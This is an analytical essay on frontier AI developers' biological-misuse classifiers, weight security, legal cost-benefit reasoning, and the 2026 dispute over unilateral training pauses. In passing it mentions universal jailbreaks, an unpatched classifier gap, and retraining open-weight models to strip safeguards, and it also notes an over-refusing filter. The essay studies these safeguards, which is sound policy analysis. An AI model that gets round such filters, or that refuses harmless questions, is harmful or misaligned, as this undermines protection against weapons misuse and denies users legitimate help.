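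Making a biological weapon involves many difficult steps, so someone using a model for help would need to ask it questions over a long period. Anthropic therefore worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get detailed answers to most questions in a field despite the safeguards. It backed up the classifiers with slower monitoring of past conversations and rewards for people who reported jailbreaks. Vetted organisations could get exemptions.

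Anthropic also tightened security around the model's weights with more than 100 controls. For example, an employee who wants access to the weights needs a second person's approval. The company also limits how fast data can leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy out files as large as the weights.

Anthropic applied these protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the need for them, although it had not established that need. It also wanted to practise using them before they became essential.

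Anthropic didn't publish a total cost. It described the extra computing as "moderate" and said that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, though some would have done so anyway. Much of the effort was organisational. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, handle complaints about blocked questions, rule on exemptions, and make sure that partners offering Claude ran the same filters. Karnofsky was unsure whether the result was worth the effort. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had managed to implement ASL-3 alone and "at reasonable costs".

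### What other developers did next

Less than a month after that launch, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) described similar protections. Monitors watch every product that uses its frontier models, block answers that look unsafe, and refer some cases to human reviewers. On July 17, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's system card, *ChatGPT agent*, treats the model as High capability in biology, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had never before based its case for a model's safety on its safeguards.

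OpenAI does not seem to have simply copied Anthropic. It was already tracking biological risk under its April 2025 framework, and by mid-June it had put early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3. It activated the full set because its models had come close to its own threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) had described Anthropic's method in January, so OpenAI may still have learned from it, but OpenAI's announcement did not credit Anthropic.

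Google had a similar reason to act. It published the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) on August 1, and The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google thought the model might have reached the company's early-warning level for helping people with few resources develop weapons. It is less clear whether Google's safeguards match Anthropic's. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) describes Anthropic's real-time classification, but for Google it mentions only formal thresholds and mitigations for more dangerous abilities.

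So three leading developers raised the same concern within about ten weeks, most likely because their models were reaching similar levels of ability. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* supports this, reporting that several companies strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices.

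Regulation explains less, because California's SB 53 was not yet in force and neither it nor the EU's obligations for general-purpose models prescribes a particular filter. Companies may still have been preparing for the EU obligations, which began to apply in August 2025. SB 53 may do more to keep filters in place once developers have written them into their published frameworks.

Anthropic may have had more influence at an earlier stage. GovAI counts 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. If OpenAI's framework led it to activate its safeguards, Anthropic deserves some indirect credit. But Karnofsky had worked with METR in 2023 to develop and promote the idea of such policies, so other companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example.

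In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that some other companies had classifiers and some did not. In April, Meta claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of requests related to biological weapons. That rate doesn't show how often persistent users would succeed. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have an 18% chance of getting at least one answer.

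In late 2026, the clearest gap is among models with published weights, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, because users can run them without the developer's filters. Anthropic's ASL-3 report acknowledges that a model with published weights might be unable to pass the standard's tests, because users could probably retrain it to remove its safeguards. It is harder to tell which closed developers lack such filters. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* notes that outsiders struggle to verify what companies do under their frameworks.

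### Five indirect benefits and the evidence for them

One benefit to other developers is evidence that a filter can withstand serious attack. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's newer system, reports that testers found no universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, this result comes from the filter's own developer, and it doesn't show that the filter has stopped anyone from making a weapon. The Australian department's summary also describes misuse safeguards in general as fragile against sophisticated attacks.

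There is better evidence for a second benefit, information about how much filters cost to run. The early version in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, so the filters used about 19% of the total. A year later, Amodei said filters made up close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. The newer paper reports a 3.5% overhead relative to the previous generation of the system, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 23.7%.

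The filters also seem to block fewer harmless questions than before. The early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The newer system refused 0.05% of queries from real users.

A rival that says it can't afford such a filter therefore has to explain why it would pay much more than Anthropic does. But these figures are for a narrow filter. Perrigo reports in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic tried not to make Claude less useful than its competitors, and that Kaplan said the company was targeting only the most dangerous misuses. A filter against a wider range of weapons might lose more customers.

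Later developers may also be able to adopt the filter more cheaply, because they can start from the published method. This includes a newer design in which a very light check covers every exchange and a larger classifier acts as a second stage. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company hopes its detailed report will help others build similar protections. It probably does help, but no other developer seems to have reported saving money this way. The fall in Anthropic's costs at least suggests that filters get cheaper with practice, as dust controls did in American textile mills.

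Fourth, a developer's filter gives regulators and courts a benchmark. HSE accepts that good practice can change when a control improves or becomes cheaper, or when people learn more about the hazard. It also suggests that designers of new plant compare their plans with the safety of the best existing designs. One careful developer's filter makes it harder for others to say that nothing better was feasible, though it doesn't set the legal minimum. Anthropic accepts a version of this reasoning, since it promises to try to match a rival's significantly better safeguard if the cost is similar.

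Karnofsky found that policymakers care a lot about whether a safety practice would slow the industry down, and that it is much easier for them to require something developers already do. Safety frameworks went from voluntary practice into law this way. Filters have not gone as far, and in February 2026 Karnofsky didn't think regulation had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards.

A developer that already has a filter can call for common rules more credibly. Amodei worries that companies will remove their classifiers to save money, and thinks the time for legislation aimed at biological weapons may be approaching. Because Anthropic already pays for such a filter, critics can't easily accuse it of demanding something it wouldn't do itself. Anthropic does have a commercial motive, since a rule requiring filters would impose new costs mainly on rivals without them, but that doesn't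 make it a bad rule.

There is little evidence that this has worked so far. Anthropic says it had a weak case for action across the industry because it was uncertain whether its models had crossed the danger threshold. More than nine months after the company activated ASL-3, Karnofsky still saw no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The experience had shown legislators that filters were practical for developers, but not that they were necessary.

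### The tugs without radios

The classic case on an industry that is slow to adopt a precaution is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a US federal appeals court decided in 1932. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they ran into a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Other tugs had heard radio warnings of the storm and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working radio.

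The tugs' owner argued that it was not yet general practice to carry a radio. Judge Learned Hand replied that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". What most companies do is usually good evidence of what is prudent, but the courts decide what the law requires, and some precautions are so important that a company must take them even if nobody else does. Suitable radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, so the court held the owner liable.

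Hand's remark about precautions that nobody takes went further than the case required. Some tugs did carry radios, and the trial judge had even found the practice almost universal. Hand wrote that where some operators had thought a device necessary, the court could at least say that they were right and "the others too slack". This point may be more useful for AI, because it allows a court to treat some companies' early adoption of a safeguard as evidence against those that did not adopt it.

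A court applying the same reasoning to a missing filter would ask whether a good one was available, what it cost and how reliable it was. ASL-3 and the research behind it provide some of that evidence. The owner of a model without a filter would then gain little by pointing out that several competitors had none either.

*The T.J. Hooper* is a weaker answer to the small-effect argument than to the argument that nobody else takes the precaution. A working radio would have helped a tug protect its own barges whatever other tugs carried, whereas an attacker stopped by one developer's filter may be able to use another model. A developer who says that the precaution would have achieved nothing would still need evidence for that claim.

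### Whether indirect benefits count in an ALARP judgment

HSE's guidance on cost-benefit analysis gives some support for counting safety benefits at rival developers. It tells duty holders to include all relevant benefits "arising from the intervention", such as avoiding an evacuation or a ban on contaminated food. If a rival installs a filter because the first developer showed it was affordable, the extra safety arguably arises from the first developer's decision.

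This probably stretches the guidance too far. HSE's examples all involve preventing accidents in the duty holder's own operations, and section 3 of the 1974 Act concerns risks from the employer's own business. It would be odd to convict a company for omitting a filter that was too expensive relative to its own risk, just because the filter might have inspired a competitor to adopt one. Some of the benefits also come from publishing the results rather than running the filter, and section 3 doesn't seem to require companies to publish research for their rivals.

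A developer that argues its misuse filter has little effect because people can turn to rivals' models is asking the regulator to consider total risk. It should then also count any effect its filter has on rivals' safeguards. If it wants to leave out that effect, it should accept that the test covers only the risk from its own model, in which case it can't cite the availability of rivals' models.

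In the earlier example of two developers who cite each other's unfiltered models as a reason not to filter their own, the first £100 million filter prevents only £20 million of harm a year, but a second would prevent another £780 million. The table shows how the case for the first filter changes if it makes the other developer more likely to install one.

| Increase in the chance that the rival installs a filter | Expected fall in total risk | Ratio of the first developer's cost to benefit |
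|---|---|---|
| None | £20 million | 5 |
| 2 percentage points | £36 million | 2.8 |
| 5 percentage points | £59 million | 1.7 |
| 10 percentage points | £98 million | 1.0 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer may leave the filter out if its choice has no influence on its rival. If including the filter makes the rival about 1.7 percentage points more likely to follow, the developer may no longer leave it out. Most of the benefit of influencing the rival would disappear if people could download an equally capable model without safeguards.

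### Speculation, overuse and early failure

Nobody can measure an influence of 1.7 percentage points, so such benefits are speculative. OpenAI was already building its own safeguards when Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, so Anthropic's example may have changed little at OpenAI. An example probably matters more to an undecided company, but good evidence about such companies is harder to find.

A developer's estimate of how many attackers would switch models is also uncertain. In assessing total risk, the developer can't rely on that guess while demanding proof that its filter would influence rivals. The case for leaving out a filter is weak if it fails as soon as the developer assumes a small influence on its rivals.

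Delay matters less than uncertainty in valuing a safety benefit. HSE's guidance discounts safety benefits at an effective rate of 1.5% a year, so a benefit that arrives in five years is still worth about 93% of its value today.

A more serious objection is that a developer could claim indirect benefits for almost anything. Anthropic already defends building leading models partly on the grounds that others can copy its safety practices. If that were enough, a company could justify a dangerous model by the good example its safeguards would set.

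Two limits would prevent most of this. A developer should get credit only for something that others can use or check, such as published costs and test results, and not for general leadership. It should count indirect benefits only as a reason to add a precaution, never to offset a risk or excuse dropping another safeguard. HSE has a comparable rule that duty holders can't use cost-benefit analysis to undermine established good practice. Evidence from a fairly cheap filter also doesn't help much in predicting whether rivals would follow a much more expensive example, such as one developer slowing development on its own.

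An early failure could discredit a safeguard. If a filter blocks too many harmless questions, customers may see safety measures as a nuisance. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, said the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were "a little too trigger-happy" at launch (Fortune, 2026). He expected Anthropic to adjust them over time, and still called the model a major step forward. A filter that misses a real attack would do more damage, because rivals could cite the failure as proof that filters don't work.

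This is a good reason to introduce a filter before a model clearly needs it, as Anthropic did. Faults are then less likely to have terrible consequences, and the developer has time to correct them. By the time Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic had learned of one universal jailbreak through its reward programme, and had fixed it after paying the researcher $25,000. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The gap was more embarrassing, but disclosing it gave other developers a reason to check their own filters for gaps.

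## Anthropic's training delay and the dispute over acting alone

The argument that a company will fall behind is strongest against a pause in training, because a pause gives rivals time to catch up. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic delayed a training run during a public dispute about whether any company should stop alone.

### What Anthropic announced

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) describes the other steps. More than 100 technical staff, including several of the most senior people working on capabilities, are moving to safety and security work. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, which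 has delayed some launches. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Amodei called this waiting period an experiment and said it might get longer.

In an explanation reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic delayed training because it wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. No incident prompted the decision, and the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026) that Anthropic is cleaning up its training data and has begun checking major new algorithms for alignment problems before training models with them.

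A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. The answer matters because only time beyond such a gap would count as a delay for safety. Outsiders can't see Anthropic's training schedule, though evaluators working inside the company might be able to.

The delay doesn't seem to have worried investors. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, although other news may have moved them. Anthropic had accepted a longer delay before. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that the company held back its Mythos model for four months.

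### The laws Amodei proposed

Amodei presented these measures as first steps towards rules that would bind every frontier developer. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees. Auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to see how well companies protect their model weights (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*).

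The two remaining proposals would slow development directly. Under the first, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Under the second, the government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

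Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also opposes letting compliance with the new law protect companies from lawsuits. Companies would still owe reasonable care, and courts would divide responsibility by fault. A rival's carelessness could then reduce a developer's share of the damages, but it wouldn't excuse the developer's own carelessness.

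### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how long the measures would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the results of its model:

| Measure | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities arrive |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and about 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
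| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two milestones |

The first figure is small because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods in December and use them in the run that starts in January. A waiting period, however, interferes with the research. While progress is slow, a two-week-old model is almost as useful as a new one, but the difference grows as AI does more of the research and models improve faster. This is probably why the estimated delay is longer for the later milestone.

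The medians come from wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The forecasters generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every incremental improvement. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid much of the delay by improving its models in small steps.

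These figures also measure only time. If Anthropic makes its weights much harder to steal by January, the model doesn't count that improvement, even though it could matter more than three days. The figures don't include any effect on rivals that copy the measures. Lifland does see some value in practising the waiting period before anyone needs a longer one.

The estimate weakens the argument that companies should refuse this kind of delay because they would fall behind. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but if the delay sets Anthropic's capabilities back by only two or three days, it uses up about 3% of that lead. The commercial loss could be larger, since customers may wait six more weeks for a product, but lost sales are an objection about cost rather than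 about falling behind.

### The case against stopping alone

The wider dispute began a few weeks earlier with *Against SURA*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander used it for the view that companies worried about AI should stop regardless of what their rivals do, that their worried employees should quit, and that countries should restrict AI even if others keep racing.

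*Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Alexander's argument. Alexander's first choice is a global pause (Plan A), but he thinks it probably won't happen, so much of the hope for a good outcome depends on Plan C, in which careful people do as well as they can in a continuing race. If those people stop or resign, others will continue the race without them. Alexander also thinks SURA makes a global pause less likely.

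Alexander's Plan C is a more detailed version of the falling-behind argument. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes it as a plan in which the careful companies first widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously capable, they pause together and use the lead to make one system safe, then release it just before other companies catch up.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, compares this with openly nationalist calls for America to win the AI race. Alexander's tone is far more careful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are essentially the same, because in both, people who consider themselves the good guys build something dangerous before the bad guys can. He would prefer a rule that makes the world better when everyone follows it.

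Alexander replied that he favours bargaining, and that his second choice after a global pause is for the most careful companies to pause together. But he rejects surrender when bargaining fails. In the reply, quoted in Pace (2026), *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, he says he wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

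Pace answers with the example of a company that switches from AI safety work to building a doomsday device, as a rival is doing, because it thinks its own people are more upstanding and understand safety slightly better. The nuclear comparison leaves out the risk that a developer will train a model it can't control and cause the catastrophe it hoped to prevent. A country can own a nuclear weapon for decades without firing it, and Ukraine's army doesn't risk destroying the world by accident. Alexander's analogies work well only if the careful developer's own risk of causing a catastrophe is low.

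### Pauses that end if nobody follows

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander chose a weak version of stopping alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a plan in which one leading developer stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments. The developer moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if other companies don't pause in response.

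Irving also disputes that a company will more readily promise to pause on the condition that its rivals do. The company would have to judge whether they had met that condition from ambiguous evidence, which companies tend not to act on. A company that goes first can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects. This seems right about starting a pause, but the company would face the same ambiguity when deciding whether to end it. If a rival stopped large training runs but continued small ones, the two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the rival had paused.

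Anthropic's delay partly resembles Irving's plan, since the company chose its own terms and moved staff to safety work. But capability research continues, and the end date depends on Anthropic's progress, not on whether rivals stop. The delay is therefore a weak test of whether one company's pause can start a general one.

Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He accepts that a global pause may well fail and that people should prepare for that, which he considers Alexander's strongest point. He thinks an extreme campaign to make careful people stop could do harm, but he expects a reasonable one to help on balance, even if the race continues. He also thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

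### What each position has to assume

| | Against stopping alone | For a pause that ends if nobody follows | For stopping whatever others do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leads | Stopping would hand the lead to a less careful developer | The lead can survive a short pause | Who leads matters less than how fast the whole field moves |
| Rivals' responses | They would mostly carry on | They might follow, and the developer could tell if they did | Stopping would help bring about wider limits, or taking part is wrong even if it doesn't |
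| Alignment progress | A careful leader can make AI safe in the time its lead provides | A few extra weeks or months of work are useful | A race leaves too little time to solve the problem |

The case against stopping alone depends on alignment being neither too easy nor too hard. If it is easy, a less careful company will probably manage it too, so it matters little who leads. If it takes many years, a lead of a few months is too short to solve it. A careful leader makes a big difference only if it can solve alignment in the time available and its rivals would fail.

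Lifland thinks alignment is too hard for this, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while America negotiates an international agreement. If China seems determined to race regardless, the companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This is also a conditional pause, but governments would make the important decisions.

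Amodei still considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. But he estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Mowshowitz reports that Amodei considers this lead long enough to take reasonable precautions. If so, competition with China can justify refusing a pause of several years, but not a six-week pause.

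### How rivals have responded

The dispute depends heavily on how rivals respond when one company acts first, and there is now a little evidence about that. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's position that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must make the rules. By late July, after the Hugging Face break-in, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) was quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying developers might have to pace their progress.

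Rivals responded more directly in September. Anthropic unilaterally committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees'. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to match this. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he said that shifting focus to safety would have downsides but would be worth it. A White House accord later recommended similar access across the industry. This is good evidence that a rival will sometimes copy a fairly undemanding measure, but weaker evidence that it would copy a long pause.

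A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own. They called for changing limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and for requiring companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. Deutscher reports that they also described a step OpenAI took with its next flagship model, similar to Anthropic's delay. OpenAI can hardly have arranged this in a few hours, so it had probably made the decision for its own reasons. Even so, Anthropic may have given up less of its lead than the length of its delay suggests.

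Google's response is less clear, but the company doesn't appear to have announced a matching delay by early December. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, the kind of progress Amodei's waiting period is meant to slow.

Agreeing on a common pace is harder than endorsing the idea. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took staff through three proposals the industry has discussed, and predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to accept one. Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver.

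An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, shows how an agreement could work. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses the relevant work, and the other developers are notified and pause related work too. They all resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. This would greatly weaken the argument about falling behind among the companies that took part, since none could use another's pause to overtake it.

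States would need a way to check one another. *Is a “Hardwired Pause” of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes an academic working group's report, which proposes replacing chips capable of training advanced AI with chips that can only run approved models. The group concluded that this could make a pause of at least ten years feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause once they could trust the others or check on them. The report does not show that leaders have that preference.

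### When the falling-behind argument is sound

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic with illustrative numbers. If fast development has about an 80% chance of going well when the careful company does it, and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then the careful company would make disaster more likely by stopping alone, raising the chance from 20% to 40%.

That calculation assumes that nobody follows. Suppose instead that rivals might join the pause, and that the chance of disaster would fall to 10% if they did. Stopping for good would then reduce the risk only if rivals were more than 67% likely to join. If the careful company would instead resume after a short time when nobody joined, having lost a tenth of its safety advantage, the chance of disaster without rivals joining would be 22%. The pause would then reduce the risk if rivals were more than 17% likely to join.

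The result also depends on how much more dangerous the rival is. The table keeps the careful company's risk at 20% and the risk after a joint pause at 10%.

| Chance of disaster if the less careful rival leads | Chance of rivals following that justifies stopping for good | Chance that justifies a short conditional pause |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 17% |
| 25% | 33% | 5% |
| 22% | 17% | 2% |

A developer that considers itself only slightly safer than its rivals therefore has little reason to fear falling behind. Stopping is also a much better bet in Irving's version, provided that the pause sacrifices little of the safety advantage. If it sacrificed half, the 17% in the first row would rise to 50%.

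These numbers favor the developer in one respect because they hold its 20% risk fixed. But Amodei acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the whole field. If its lead makes everyone hurry, the developer has helped create some of the danger it hopes to manage.

### How to check the argument

A developer can check how much of its lead it would lose by taking a precaution. It should compare its models with its rivals' and estimate the delay in capabilities, as the AI Futures Project did, instead of just counting calendar weeks. A filter, a security upgrade or a six-week delay may reduce the lead very little.

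It is harder to show that the developer is safer than whoever would overtake it. The developer's own opinion is poor evidence, since almost every company thinks well of its safety work. Evaluators with similar access to several companies could compare how securely each company stores its model weights, how often its models misbehave, and whether its managers act on warnings. The evaluator commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI make this comparison more practical, if both companies allow the results to be published.

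The developer's past conduct is also evidence, because a lead protects the public only if the company is willing to give some of it up. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months and delayed its next training run, and both count in its favour. If a company cites its lead as a safety resource but never gives any of it up, the lead is only a commercial advantage. A company could make its claim easier to test by stating in advance what it would delay, and for how long, if its safeguards weren't ready.

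A developer may also lose less influence by falling from first place to second than the argument assumes. Anthropic says its good practices spread because rivals want to attract the same staff and customers. Amodei concedes that this still works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to race for first place, particularly since he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. A developer that cites its influence therefore has to show how much of it would be lost in second place.

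Buterin's objection applies even to a sincere developer. Anthropic can worry about OpenAI, OpenAI can worry about a less careful American rival, and all of them can worry about China. A Chinese developer can say that a few American companies shouldn't control such an important technology, a concern Buterin has some sympathy for. Each can make its argument as long as it believes someone worse would take its place, even though they can't all be the most careful company.

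Some of the companies may be right about their rivals. But a regulator who took each company at its word would let them all keep racing, including the ones the others fear. The regulator could instead ask each company to prove its claim about its rivals, or require all of them to slow down together.
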